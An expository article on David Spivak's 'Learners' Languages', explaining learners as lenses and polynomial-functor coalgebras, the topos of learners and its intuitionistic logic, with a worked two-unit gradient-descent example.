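# David Spivak's "Learners' Languages": polynomial functors and a logic for learning systems

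## What is a learner, and what did the first account of it leave unexplained?

David Spivak's *Learners' Languages* is a short paper in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together by composition. Spivak, a mathematician at the Topos Institute, posted it in March 2021, presented it at the Applied Category Theory conference that year and revised it in June 2025. The structure called Org in the 2021 text is called Sys in the revision. A learner is a component that turns inputs into outputs and adjusts in response to examples. Spivak's central claim is that a learner is a state machine whose interface has the form of a polynomial, and that all the learners from one fixed set to another form a topos, a mathematical setting with its own logic. He proposes that logic as a language for specifying how a learner behaves.

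Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras introduced the notion of a learner in an earlier paper, *Backprop as Functor* (2019), to answer a question about machine learning. They asked whether an algorithm that learns functions from A to B and another that learns functions from B to C are enough to build an algorithm that learns functions from A to C. They are not, because the construction needs an additional ingredient.

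### Composition and the parts of a learner

A category consists of objects, morphisms (arrows from one object to another) and a rule for composing arrows. An arrow from A to B followed by an arrow from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. Composition must be associative, and every object needs an identity arrow, which leaves unchanged any arrow it is composed with. Sets and functions are the standard example. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. Composing two arrows and then applying the functor gives the same result as applying the functor to each and then composing. In many categories, including the ones here, arrows can also run side by side; mathematicians call such categories monoidal.

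A learner from A to B is a set P of parameters together with three functions:

- implement, I : P × A → B, which computes an output from a parameter and an input;
- update, U : P × A × B → P, which takes the current parameter and a training pair (a, b) and returns a new parameter;
- request, r : P × A × B → A, which takes the same data and returns a corrected input.

That is the whole definition. The sets need not contain numbers, no derivative appears anywhere, and no axiom obliges the update to improve anything.

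A learner on its own does not need the request function, as Fong and colleagues grant, because learning requires only parameters, implement and update. The request function matters once a second learner is downstream. Suppose a learner (P, I, U, r) from A to B is followed by a learner (Q, J, V, s) from B to C, and the two together receive a training pair (a, c). The downstream learner can train on (I(p, a), c), because I(p, a) is the input it received. The upstream learner needs a pair in A × B, but the training data contain no element of B to serve as its target. The downstream request s(q, I(p, a), c) supplies one. In the slides of a September 2018 talk under the same title, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2018) summarised this as "composition creates local training data". The composite has parameter set P × Q, and its own request is the upstream request computed with that target, so a third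 learner could join further upstream.

When three learners are composed, the brackets in the resulting parameter set depend on which two are composed first, so composition is not strictly associative. Fong and colleagues therefore count two learners as the same arrow when a bijection between their parameter sets matches up all three functions. Sets and learners then form a monoidal category, which they name Learn.

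### Gradient descent as a functor

Gradient descent trains a network by moving each weight a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and backpropagation is the usual way of computing those directions, working backwards from the output. The main theorem of *Backprop as Functor* relates Learn to a category of differentiable functions with adjustable weights. The objects of that category are the spaces ℝⁿ, and an arrow from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ is a differentiable function I : ℝᵏ × ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, where the k extra coordinates are the weights. Fix a step size ε > 0 and an error function e(x, y) comparing an output x with a target y. Write E(p, a, b) for the total error, that is, e summed over the output coordinates. The functor takes each such I to the learner with

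U(p, a, b) = p − ε∇ₚE(p, a, b) and r(p, a, b) = fₐ(∇ₐE(p, a, b)).

So the update is ordinary gradient descent. The request is the gradient with respect to the input, passed through a decoding function fₐ. This function is the inverse of the derivative ∂e/∂x, taken as a function of the target with x fixed at the input value a. The theorem requires that inverse to exist. For the squared error ½(x − y)², the derivative is x − y, which is its own inverse as a function of y, so the request is a − ∇ₐE. Cross-entropy, a widely used error function, does not quite meet this condition because its derivative is undefined when an output is exactly 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues point out that outputs normally stay strictly between those values, where the formulas still work.

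Because the assignment is a functor, gradient descent produces the same weights whether one joins the pieces of a network into a single function and trains the whole, or turns each piece into a learner, with its own update and request, and then joins the learners. This holds for any differentiable pieces, not only the layers of a neural network, and for any way of dividing the network.

### Two units, worked through

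The smallest network that involves composition has an upstream unit that multiplies its input by a weight p and a downstream unit that multiplies the result by a weight q. For example, suppose the weights start at p = 2 and q = 3, and the network trains on input 1 with target 5, using half the squared error and ε = 0.1.

| Step | Rule | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream output | b = pa | 2 × 1 = 2 |
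| Downstream output | qb | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Downstream update | q − εb(qb − c) | 3 − 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Downstream request | b′ = b − q(qb − c) | 2 − 3 × 1 = −1 |
| Upstream update, on the pair (1, −1) | p − εa(pa − b′) | 2 − 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 1.7 |
| New output | new q × new p × a | 2.8 × 1.7 × 1 = 4.76 |

The output has moved from 6 to 4.76, and the error from 0.5 to about 0.03. Taking the same step on the whole network at once gives the same new weights. The error is ½(qpa − c)², so by the chain rule its derivative is (qpa − c)·qa = 1 × 3 = 3 with respect to p and (qpa − c)·pa = 1 × 2 = 2 with respect to q. A step of 0.1 then takes p to 1.7 and q to 2.8. In the unit-by-unit calculation, the upstream unit received neither the target 5 nor the weight 3, only the number −1, which carried all the information about them that its update required.

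The upstream unit needs the request because it can't train on the final target, 5, instead. The unit's output is 2, so training towards 5 raises p to 2.3, and with q at 2.8 the network's output becomes 6.44, which is further from the target than it was before training. In general, the final target can't be used at all, because it belongs to C and the upstream unit needs an element of B.

The example also shows that the word "request" is slightly misleading. Fong and colleagues describe the request as a corrected input that would reduce the error if used. But with an input of −1 and its old weight, the downstream unit would output −3, which is much further from 5 than 6 was. (An input of 5/3 would have given 5.) The request is −1 because the upstream unit subtracts its target from its output, and 2 − (−1) = 3 is the gradient it needs. The request encodes this gradient as a point of B so that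 the types match. For the same reason, the request must use a step of 1 and not 0.1. A request of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 would have moved p only to 1.97, and the two procedures would no longer agree.

Hedges, Fong and colleagues write in *Bundles, Lenses & Machine Learning* that actual backpropagation passes gradients backwards, while the request passes a finite step in the gradient direction, and they call this "a hack". It is needed because the objects of Learn are bare sets, which cannot represent a gradient as something distinct from a point. They credit Learn with one benefit, that it covers more than gradient-based machine learning.

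### Learners as lenses

Programmers and database theorists had been studying almost the same structure under another name, the lens. They use lenses to keep a source and a view of it consistent. A lens from A to B is a pair of functions, one carrying data forward, A → B, and one carrying a response back, A × B → A. If A is a set of customer records and B a set of cities, the forward function reads the city off a record, and the backward function takes a record and a new city and returns the record with the city changed.

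When its parameter is fixed at p = 2, the upstream unit has the forward function a ↦ 2a and the request function (a, b) ↦ a − 2(2a − b), which together form a lens from ℝ to ℝ. Changing p changes the lens, so a learner is a family of lenses, one for each parameter value, plus an update rule for moving between them.

A learner can be described more compactly by treating the parameter as one more input. A learner from A to B is then a lens from A × P to B. Its forward function is implement, and its backward function returns an element of A × P, whose A part is the request and whose P part is the update. This is an instance of the Para construction, which works on any monoidal category. Para keeps the objects and redefines an arrow from X to Y as a parameter object P together with an original arrow from X ⊗ P to Y, where ⊗ means "side by side". Composing two such arrows sets their parameters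 side by side. Applying Para to Euclidean spaces and differentiable functions gives the functions with weights from which the theorem starts. Applying it to lenses gives learners, including their composition rule. Spivak writes this result as Learn ≅ Para(SLens), where SLens is the category of simple lenses.

The two-unit network is an example of this recipe. In the forward pass, the triple (a, p, q) = (1, 2, 3) becomes (b, q) = (2, 3) and then the output 6. In the backward pass, the target 5 turns (b, q) = (2, 3) into (−1, 2.8). The −1 is then the first unit's target, and it turns (a, p) = (1, 2) into (−5, 1.7). The new weights are p = 1.7 and q = 2.8, and −5 is the request that the pair of units would send to anything further upstream.

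Spivak says only that people "soon realized" this, and names nobody. Several people contributed, partly through work on game theory. In his 2018 slides, Fong had already matched the parts of a learner to those of an open game, Jules Hedges's model of games with inputs and outputs: parameters to strategies, implement to play, and request to coutility, a payoff that flows backward. Hedges had shown that an open game is a family of lenses with a best-response function attached. Fong and Johnson then linked learners to lenses directly in *Lenses and Learners*, a workshop paper from June 2019. They record that a lens is a learner with only one parameter value, which Fong thanks Hedges for pointing out, and they describe learners as a "parametrised version of asymmetric lenses". They also give the content of the Para formula without using the name: they turn each learner into a single lens out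 of P × A and note that composing those lenses, with the spare parameter carried alongside, reproduces the composition of learners.

Three months later, at a workshop in Birmingham, Hedges and colleagues presented the Para construction for an arbitrary monoidal category. At the same workshop, *Dioptics* (Dalrymple, 2019) explicitly gave the other description, that a learner is exactly a family of lenses with an update function. Dalrymple wanted a common generalisation of learners and open games, and conjectured that Learn is equivalent to one instance of the general pattern.

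Fong and Johnson hoped that lenses would offer more than new vocabulary. Database lenses usually obey laws, and these translate into conditions on learners. One law requires that a learner which already gives the right answer change nothing and request no change to its input. Gradient descent with squared error satisfies it. The other requires that, after the update, the requested input produce exactly the target. Gradient descent fails this law badly. In the example, the downstream unit has a new weight of 2.8 and a requested input of −1, so it gives −2.8 when the target is 5. Fong and Johnson concede that this law is too strong for incremental learning, though they consider a learner that obeyed it desirable in some sense.

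It is doubtful that the lens laws separate good learners from bad ones. Suppose a learner's parameter is a complete lookup table from A to B, its update overwrites the entry for a with b, and its request returns a unchanged. This learner satisfies both laws but does not generalise at all. Its request is also useless to the learner before it, because returning a unchanged indicates that the earlier learner's output needed no correction. The definition of a learner has no axioms, so it leaves open what makes one good.

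The request was added to the theory because learners could not be composed without it. Recasting learners as lenses explains the request as the backward half of a lens, but nobody had explained the shape of the lens either. It was unclear why an arrow from A to B should be this particular pair of functions, or why what comes back to A should be an element of A, when in backpropagation it is really a gradient. Hedges and colleagues, who also use a more general lens in which what comes back need not be an element of A, describe the composition of learners as "fiddly" and say the same of lenses.

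Spivak starts *Learners' Languages* from the complaint that the notation (P, I, U, R) has become heavy and "the structure seems to be getting lost". Even the formula Learn ≅ Para(SLens) seems ad hoc, because the arrows of SLens are still "mathematically unmotivated". He motivates them by identifying lenses as the ordinary maps between polynomial functors of one special form, a sum of A copies of y^A.

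## How do polynomial functors turn a learner into a state machine?

The polynomials in Spivak's paper look like those of school algebra, but each one describes an interface. Take 2y² + 1, which is short for y² + y² + y⁰. Spivak (2021) reads each term as one output that a system can show, which he calls a position. The exponent of the term gives the inputs that the system accepts while it shows that output, and he calls these directions. A system with the interface 2y² + 1 therefore has three possible outputs. It accepts two inputs at each of the first two and none at the third, where it stops for good. In general the exponents are sets, and a polynomial p is a sum of terms y^(p[i]), where i runs over the positions and p[i] is the set of directions at i. (From here on p, q and r stand for polynomials, and the weights of the two-unit example appear only as numbers.)

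Such a polynomial is also a functor from sets to sets. The term y^A takes a set X to the set of all lists with one entry from X for each element of A, and the plus sign means disjoint union. So 2y² + 1 takes a three-element set to a set with 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 elements.

### Forward on positions, backward on directions

A map from p to q is a natural transformation, meaning a rule that turns elements of p(X) into elements of q(X) in the same way for every set X. For example, a map from y² to y³ turns each pair (x₁, x₂) of elements of X into a triple. The rule can't depend on any facts about X, so each entry of the triple has to be a copy of x₁ or x₂, as in (x₁, x₁, x₂). The map therefore amounts to a function in the opposite direction, from the three positions in the triple to the two positions in the pair.

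If the polynomials have several terms, the rule also picks a term of q for each term of p. A map from p to q therefore consists of a function from the positions of p to the positions of q and, for each position i of p, a function from the directions at the image of i back to the directions at i.

Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, illustrate this with a coin jar and its owner. The jar has two positions, open and closed. It accepts a penny, nickel, dime or quarter when open and nothing when closed. The owner's positions are moods, and the directions at each mood are things the owner might do in that mood. The map sends each mood forward to a position of the jar, so a needy owner keeps it open and a content one keeps it closed. It sends each coin that arrives back to an action, so a needy owner spends a penny but saves anything larger.

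The polynomial Ay^A has the elements of A as its positions and, at every position, the elements of A again as its directions. A map from Ay^A to By^B is a function A → B together with, for each a in A, a function B → A. The second part is the same as a single function A × B → A, so the map is a lens. These maps also compose as lenses do. If f and g are the forward functions of two lenses and f♯ and g♯ are the backward ones, the backward function of the composite sends (a, c) to f♯(a, g♯(f(a), c)). Hedges and colleagues found this rule fiddly, but for polynomials it is the composition of natural transformations.

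Lenses have a backward function because maps between polynomials have one. This answers the complaint that lenses were unmotivated, at least as far as their shape goes. It does not explain why the value sent back to A should itself be an element of A, which follows from choosing Ay^A as the interface. Any other set could be the exponent, and maps between the resulting polynomials are the more general lenses that Hedges and colleagues also use. In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak (2026) instead takes the directions at a point to be the possible gradients there.

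### An interface whose outputs are lenses

A lens is one fixed connection between two interfaces, but a learner's lens changes as the learner trains. To describe a changing lens, Spivak needs an interface whose outputs are lenses, which he builds using two standard constructions.

The parallel product p ⊗ q puts two interfaces side by side. Its positions are pairs of positions, one from p and one from q, and its directions are pairs of directions. The internal hom [p, q] is defined so that, for every polynomial r, maps from r ⊗ p to q correspond one to one with maps from r to [p, q].

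This requirement determines [p, q] completely, and the case r = y^D, where y^D has one position and a set D of directions, is enough to find it. A map from y^D ⊗ p to q assigns to each position i of p a position j of q, and to each direction at j a pair consisting of a direction of p at i and an element of D. Without the elements of D, these assignments form a map φ from p to q. The elements of D are given by a function into D from the set of all pairs (i, e), where i is a position of p and e is a direction of q at φ(i). Under the correspondence, this same data must give a map from y^D to [p, q], which is a position of [p, q] together with a function from the directions there into D. So the positions of [p, q] must be the maps φ from p to q, and the directions at φ must be the pairs (i, e), which record the position output by p and the direction that came back.

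For Ay^A and By^B the positions are lenses. There are B^A possible forward functions and A^(AB) possible backward ones, where AB is short for A × B, and the directions at every lens are the pairs (a, b). This gives

[Ay^A, By^B] = B^A A^(AB) y^(AB).

If A and B have two elements each, there are 2² = 4 forward functions and 2⁴ = 16 backward ones, which combine into 64 lenses. The polynomial is 64y⁴, with one position for each lens and four directions at each position, one for each possible training pair.

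### A learner is a machine with this interface

A coalgebra for p is a set S of states with a function from S to p(S). An element of p(S) is a position and a state for each direction at that position. The function gives each state an output (the position) and a next state for each input (direction) accepted there.

The familiar case is the Moore machine. Its interface is By^A, so it accepts the same inputs A whatever its output. Niu and Spivak describe one with three states (left, right and bottom), inputs red and blue, and outputs 0 and 1. The left state outputs 0 and the other two output 1. Red always leads to the left state. Blue leads from the left state to the right state, from the right state to the bottom state, and from the bottom state to itself. If the machine starts in the bottom state, the inputs red, red, blue, red produce the outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

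With a general polynomial, the available inputs can vary with the output but not with the hidden state. Niu and Spivak defend this restriction by arguing that an outsider could notice a change in the available inputs, so the change ought to appear in the output.

Spivak's Proposition 2.18 identifies the learners from A to B with the coalgebras for [Ay^A, By^B]. The proof is a substitution. Putting a set P in place of y in the formula above gives B^A × A^(AB) × P^(AB), and a function from P into this product is the same as three separate functions:

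- P → B^A, which is the same as P × A → B, the implement function;
- P → A^(AB), which is the same as P × A × B → A, the request function;
- P → P^(AB), which is the same as P × A × B → P, the update function.

Each line uses currying. A function that takes a parameter and returns a function of *a* is equivalent to a function of both the parameter and *a*.

The machine's state is the parameter, its input is a training pair, and its output is the current pair of implement and request functions, rather than the value a network computes from a given input. For example, the upstream unit with weight 2 outputs the function a ↦ 2a along with its request function. The machine takes a step only when it receives a training pair, so using the unit to compute 2 × 7 does not change its state.

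A learner's interface has the same directions at every position, so every learner is an ordinary Moore machine whose inputs are training pairs and whose outputs are lenses, and the full generality of polynomials isn't needed. Even with two-element A and B and only two parameter values, there are (64 × 16)² = 1,048,576 learners, because each parameter value has 64 possible lenses and 2⁴ = 16 ways to respond to the four training pairs.

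### Maps between learners

Proposition 2.18 also covers the maps between learners. A map from a learner with parameters P to one with parameters P′ is a function f : P → P′ that satisfies two conditions. The parameters p and f(p) must give the same implement and request functions, and updating p on a training pair and then applying f must give the same result as applying f first and then updating. In slides for a September 2021 seminar talk, Spivak calls this requirement "very strong", because it forces p and f(p) to behave identically for all time.

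Fong and colleagues compared learners only through bijections, but f need not be a bijection. For example, suppose a learner stores a weight and a count of the training pairs it has received, and the count affects nothing else. Dropping the count gives a map to the learner that stores only the weight.

A coalgebra S → p(S) contains the same data as a map of polynomials Sy^S → p. The forward function of this map gives each state its output, and the backward function takes a state and an input to the next state. Spivak warns against defining a map between two machines as a map from Sy^S to S′y^(S′) that is compatible with their maps to p, as the Para construction would suggest, because a function f : S → S′ doesn't supply the backward function that such a map requires.

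The compatibility condition is also too weak to ensure that two machines keep producing the same outputs. Suppose one machine has a single state and always shows 0, while another shows 0 once and then 1 forever. Let the forward function send the single state to the second machine's first state, and let the backward function always return the single state. This map satisfies the condition because the present outputs agree and the backward function turns the second machine's next state into the correct next state of the first. But the forward function doesn't have to send the first machine's next state to the second's, and the outputs differ from the second step on. Spivak shows in the 2026 paper that the two definitions agree when f is a bijection, because its inverse can then serve as the backward function.

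### The two units as machines

In *Backprop as Functor*, the rule for composing learners was part of the definition of Learn. It now follows from the internal hom.

Setting r = [p, q] in the defining property, the identity map on [p, q] corresponds to a map from [p, q] ⊗ p to q, called evaluation. Given a map φ and a position i of p, evaluation shows φ(i). When a direction e comes back, evaluation passes it through φ's backward function to p, and it gives the pair (i, e) to [p, q]. Using evaluation twice takes p to q and then q to r, which gives a map from [p, q] ⊗ [q, r] ⊗ p to r. By the defining property again, this corresponds to a map

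[p, q] ⊗ [q, r] → [p, r].

In the forward direction, the composition map composes a map φ from p to q with a map ψ from q to r. In the backward direction, it takes one input for the pair of machines and produces an input for each. In the table, b is the first learner's output on a, and b′ is the second learner's request.

| | Any interfaces | Two learners | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the pair | (i, e) | (a, c) | (1, 5) |
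| Input to the first machine | (i, ψ♯(φ(i), e)) | (a, b′) | (1, −1) |
| Input to the second machine | (φ(i), e) | (b, c) | (2, 5) |

One joins two learners by running them in parallel, so that the state is a pair of parameters, and translating the inputs and outputs through this map. The two-unit network starts in state (2, 3), and the inputs in the last column move it to (1.7, 2.8), as before. The same construction works for machines that connect any polynomial interfaces, and Spivak collects these machines in Org.

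### Everything a machine could show

A tree can represent a machine's behaviour from a given state. For an interface p, a p-tree is a rooted tree, possibly infinite, in which every node is labelled with a position of p and has one branch for each direction at that position. Unfolding a machine from a state gives a p-tree whose root is labelled with the state's output. The root has one branch for each input the state accepts, and each branch leads to the tree of the state that follows that input.

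Spivak's illustration is a machine with the interface 2y² + 1. Lieven Le Bruyn goes through it in a blog post, *Learners and Poly*, with green and yellow as the positions that accept two inputs and red as the one that accepts none. For example, such a machine could have one state of each colour and inputs called left and right. Suppose left leads from green back to green and right leads to yellow, while from yellow left leads to green and right leads to red. The tree from the green state then begins as follows:

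| Inputs so far | Outputs, from left to right |
|---|---|
| 0 | green |
| 1 | green, yellow |
| 2 | green, yellow, green, red |
| 3 | green, yellow, green, red, green, yellow |

The last row has six entries instead of eight because the red node has no branches. The other branches continue, so the tree is infinite even though the machine has only three states.

For some interfaces the trees are easy to list. With the interface y + 1, a machine either continues or stops at each step, so a tree is determined by its number of steps, which may be infinite. Learners between two-element sets have the interface 64y⁴, so each node carries one of 64 lenses and has four branches. There are 64⁵, or about a billion, ways to assign lenses to just the root and its four children.

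The p-trees form a machine whose states are the trees. Each tree outputs the position at its root. An input picks a branch from the root, and the tree at the end of that branch is the next state. Every machine with interface p has exactly one map into the machine of trees, which sends each state to its tree. This makes the machine of trees the terminal coalgebra.

Someone outside a machine can only choose inputs and watch outputs, so they can't distinguish two states with the same tree, which produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. If the trees differ, they differ at some node, and the finite sequence of inputs leading to that node reveals the difference. A single run follows only one path, so seeing more of the tree would require restarting the machine in the same state. In Niu and Spivak's three-state machine, the right and bottom states have the same tree, because both output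 1, go to the left state on red and go to the bottom state on blue. Merging them would give a two-state machine that behaves identically.

As Le Bruyn points out, states with the same output can still have different trees. In the two-unit network, the weights (2, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 6) all give the same output, because each multiplies the input by 6 and the request function depends only on that product. The states (2, 3) and (3, 2) also have the same tree. The gradient step for each weight uses the other weight, so swapping the weights before training just swaps them afterwards. For example, the training pair (1, 5) takes these states to (1.7, 2.8) and (2.8, 1.7), which both multiply by 4.76. No amount of training data will distinguish them. The same training pair takes (1, 6) to (0.4, 5.9), which multiplies by 2.36, so one pair is enough to show that (1, 6) has a different tree from the other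 two.

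## What can the logic of learners say, and what can it not?

The logic comes from grouping a machine's states by their trees. In the two-unit network, the we
ights (2, 3), (3, 2), (−2, −3) and (−3, −2) have the same tree, and no other pair has it, because the tree depends only on the product of the weights and the sum of their squares. Training on (1, 5) sends these four states into the set of states that share a tree with (1.7, 2.8). The whole network divides this way into sets of states, one for each tree, and each branch gives a function between sets.

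### Machines as set-valued functors

By Spivak's Theorem 3.3, a machine amounts to such a family of sets and functions. The p-trees are the objects of a category in which an arrow from T to T′ is a finite path from the root of T to a node where the subtree is T′. Each arrow breaks down into single branches in exactly one way, so this is the free category on the graph of p-trees. The theorem's precise statement is that the category of machines with interface p is equivalent to the category of functors from this free category to sets.

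The proof constructs a functor from a machine and a machine from a functor. Given a machine, the functor assigns to T the set of states whose tree is T, and to a branch the function that moves each of those states along the corresponding input. Because the category is free, one function per branch is enough to define a functor. Given a functor, the states of the machine are all the elements of the functor's sets. An element of the set at T outputs the label at T's root, and an input moves it by the function for that branch. By induction on depth, this element unfolds to T again, so the two constructions undo each other. A map of machines preserves trees, so it splits into one function for each tree, which is what a map between functors requires.

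By a standard theorem, the functors from any small category to sets form a topos. One can therefore treat machines much like sets. One can form their products and function spaces, and pick out parts of a machine using formulas with "and", "implies", "for all" and "there exists". The learners from A to B also form a topos, because [Ay^A, By^B] is a polynomial.

Spivak presents the theorem as a review of a known fact. Worrell, in *A note on coalgebras and presheaves* (2005), proved a more general version that covers machines built on set-valued functors as well as on sets. Porst and Dzierzon, in *On Coalgebras which are Algebras*, proved the polynomial case, including the unique splitting of arrows into single branches. It follows that a machine is an algebra whose operations each take one argument and satisfy no equations, which is what their title refers to. *Structures on Categories of Polynomials*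 (2023) later extended the underlying correspondence from sets to any category with finite limits. The new step in Spivak's paper is to apply the theorem to learners.

### Propositions and truth values

A logical proposition about machines with interface p is a set of p-trees that contains every subtree of each of its members. This condition comes from the topos, where a statement without free variables corresponds to a part of the terminal object. The terminal object has one element for each tree, and a part that contains the element for a tree T must also contain the element for the tree at the end of every branch from T. So a proposition that holds of a machine now will continue to hold, whatever inputs arrive.

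A formula can also describe a particular learner. It then picks out a set of parameters that is closed under update, meaning that training any parameter in the set on any pair gives a parameter in the set. Such a formula can separate parameters that have the same tree. For example, in the learner that stores a weight and a count of its training pairs, "the count is at least ten" is a formula because the count never falls. It can separate parameters with the same tree because the count has no effect on the tree.

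A parameter outside the set may still enter it later, so "true" and "false" are not the only truth values. As Le Bruyn explains in *Learners' logic*, the truth value at a state is a set of paths that contains every continuation of each path in it. For a formula about a learner, these paths are the training sequences that bring the parameter into the set of parameters.

The interface y + 1 is small enough to list everything. Number its trees 0, 1, 2, … and ∞ by how often the machine shows "go" before it stops. Each step takes n to n − 1 and leaves ∞ unchanged. A proposition may contain no finite tree, all of them, or those from 0 up to some n, and in each case it may or may not contain ∞. "Stopped" is the proposition {0}. At the tree 3, its truth value is "from the third step on", which is one of five possible values there. (The others are "from now on", "from the first step on", "from the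 second step on" and "never".)

The negation of a proposition contains the trees that have no subtree in that proposition, counting each tree as a subtree of itself. Every finite tree has 0 as a subtree, so the negation of "stopped" is {∞}. Negating again gives the trees that do not have ∞ as a subtree, which are exactly the finite trees.

| Proposition | Trees |
|---|---|
| stopped | 0 |
| not stopped | ∞ |
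| not not stopped | 0, 1, 2, 3, … |
| stopped or not stopped | 0 and ∞ |

The last row shows that excluded middle fails. In this logic, "not stopped" means that the machine will never stop, so a machine that will stop after three more steps satisfies neither "stopped" nor "not stopped". Proof by contradiction also fails, because "not not stopped" is weaker than "stopped".

With this interface, double negation means that the machine will stop, but only because the machine has only one possible input at each step. In the machine with green, yellow and red states, two right inputs in a row lead from green to red, where the machine halts, and one is enough from yellow. So the tree from green belongs to the double negation of "halted", even though the machine stays green forever if every input is left. In his September 2021 slides, Spivak describes the double negation of φ as "capable of φ", meaning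 that there is always still a way to bring φ about.

The slides also list statements about a machine that outputs three colours and receives two. Spivak compares a proposition to a character inhabiting the body that the interface provides. The table gives some of his examples and the test that decides each one.

| Statement | Proposition? | One step later |
|---|---|---|
| Only green and red ever appear | Yes | Still true |
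| The output is always red or always green | Yes | Still true |
| No output appears twice in a row | Yes | Still true |
| After finitely many steps, red never appears again | Yes | True, with no longer to wait |
| The first output is red | No | The new first output may be green |
| The next three outputs are red or blue | No | The condition now covers a fourth output, which may be green |

Spivak's longer examples include rules of the form "whenever two reds arrive in a row, then …", which apply at every step. Another uses double negation to express that the machine never loses the ability to respond tit for tat.

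The same test applies to statements about training. "From the hundredth training pair on, the error stays below 0.1" passes, because if it is true now, it is still true one step later, when the wait is one pair shorter. "For the next hundred pairs the error stays below 0.1" fails for the same reason as the last row of the table. "The error falls below 0.1 at some point" also fails, because the error may later rise and never fall below 0.1 again. The logic can therefore express that an improvement will be permanent from a given deadline on, but not that it will last for a limited time.

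### Gradient descent as a proposition

Proposition 3.5 gives a way to construct propositions. One chooses a set Q of allowed positions and then, for each position in Q and each direction there, specifies which positions in Q may come next. The trees that satisfy both conditions at every node form a proposition, because every node of a subtree is also a node of the whole tree. (As printed, the second condition requires a tree to belong to a set of positions. It must mean the label at the tree's root.) "No output appears twice in a row" has this form, where Q contains all three colours and each colour may be followed only by the other two.

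Spivak applies the recipe to gradient descent in Example 3.6. Suppose a learner computes a smooth function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ that depends on parameters in ℝᵏ. The allowed positions are the lenses whose forward function is f at some parameter value and whose backward function pulls gradients back along the derivative. The rule for the next position describes how the learner updates its current parameter on a training pair. Spivak omits the details of the update, which he considers important for implementation but not for understanding the idea.

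Spivak does not discuss one detail that does affect the idea. The recipe allows the next lens to depend only on the present lens and the training pair, but gradient descent uses the parameter. In the two-unit network, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same lens, but training on the pair (1, 5) changes the first to 4.76x and the second to 2.36x. The present lens and the training pair therefore do not determine the next lens.

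Loosening the rule to permit any function that some suitable weights could reach makes the proposition too weak, because it then contains trees that gradient descent never produces. For example, the loosened rule permits a tree that goes from 6x to 2.36x and then, on the same training pair, to 3.77x, because gradient descent from equal weights with product 2.36 would make that second move. But gradient descent goes from 6x to 2.36x only if the weights start at (1, 6) or at a pair obtained from it by swapping the weights or changing both signs. From all of these starting weights, the second step leads to 11.76x.

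The recipe works when the function determines the parameter, as with a single weight w and the function wx. Multi-layer networks rarely satisfy this condition. In a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. The same rescaling takes (1, 6) to (2, 3).

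Gradient descent is still a logical proposition, though, by a different construction, which collects the trees of all the parameter values into one set. Any subtree of one of these trees is the tree of an updated parameter, so the set is closed under subtrees. For the two-unit network, the set contains the tree of every pair of weights, and a learner satisfies the proposition if each of its states behaves exactly like some pair of weights under gradient descent. The general fact behind this is Rutten's lemma that the image of a map between machines is closed under the steps of the target machine. *How to write a coequation* (Dahlqvist and Schmid, 2021) uses the lemma for the same purpose. In the internal language, the proposition is "there exists a parameter", where "exists" ranges over the gradient-descent learner as a type.

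This repair works for every learner, including useless ones, because it collects whatever the learner does. It confirms Spivak's claim that gradient descent is a proposition, but the resulting specification is no shorter than the algorithm and no easier to check.

Later papers avoid the problem by describing gradient descent as a machine. In *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, Shapiro and Spivak (2022) define a state as a parameterised function together with its current parameter value. Only the value changes during training. Spivak's 2026 paper also takes the weights as the states.

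### Assumptions about the data

A proposition has to remain true after every input that the interface accepts, and a learner's interface accepts every pair in A × B. This makes it hard to state properties that hold only when the data are reasonable. Suppose a learner computes wx, with a step of 0.1, and the condition is that w lies between −1 and 1. Updates preserve this condition if every input a also lies between −1 and 1 and every target is ta for some slope t in the same range, because each update then moves w part of the way towards t. But the interface also accepts the pair (0.5, 1), which has slope 2 and moves w from 1 to 1.025.

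Adding "as long as the data have been good so far" does not help, because the condition must hold afresh at every node, including those that come after a bad pair. For example, at w = 1.025, the good pair (0.5, 0.5) lowers the weight only to about 1.024, which is still outside the range.

One solution is to restrict the interface. A map of polynomials can keep the positions unchanged and retain only the permitted training pairs as directions. Composing the learner with this map gives a machine with the same states but fewer inputs, and the range from −1 to 1 is then closed under update. However, this is a statement in the topos of the restricted interface, not in the topos of all learners from A to B.

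Another solution, in Spivak's 2026 paper, is an environment machine that supplies the training data. At each step it emits an input and a label and receives gradients in return. It may ignore the gradients, in which case it can act as a fixed dataset, or use them to adapt the data to the learner. Connecting it to the learner and a loss function gives a system with no outside inputs, whose interface is y. Since y has only one tree, its only logical propositions are "true" and "false", so any informative formula has to be about the joint states of the learner and its environment.

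### Proofs, algorithms and probabilities

The rules of intuitionistic higher-order logic, which is roughly ordinary logic without the law of excluded middle, hold in every topos, so proofs that follow those rules are valid for learners. Spivak gives no additional rules specific to machines and no algorithm for deciding whether a given learner satisfies a proposition.

The logic has no probabilities either. Practitioners usually train on randomly sampled data and want statements such as "the error falls below 0.1 with probability 95%". A p-tree lists the possible inputs but not their probabilities, so no set of trees expresses such a statement. Spivak raised a related problem in his slides, using the interface 2y with outputs heads and tails. Each tree is then a single infinite sequence of fixed values, and he asks what statistical notion would replace randomness, suggesting "normal" with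 a question mark. A normal sequence contains every block of outcomes as often as a fair coin would produce it on average. A normal sequence stays normal when its first term is removed, so normality is a proposition, but it describes frequencies within one sequence, not the chance that a machine will do something. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Spivak puts probabilities into the interface, with distributions as positions and their outcomes as directions. This records the probabilities but doesn't provide a logic for reasoning about them.

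Computer scientists had already developed temporal logics for the same kind of machine. Jacobs (1999), in *The Temporal Logic of Coalgebras via Galois Algebras*, starts with any set of states, whether or not steps preserve it. The next-time operator takes this set to the states whose immediate successors all lie in it. An invariant is a set that every step preserves, and the "henceforth" operator gives the largest invariant inside a given set. Jacobs's example uses infinite sequences of bits, numbered from zero, and the condition that bit 10 is 0. Next-time turns this into the condition that bit 11 is 0, while henceforth turns the original condition into the requirement that every bit from number 10 on is 0.

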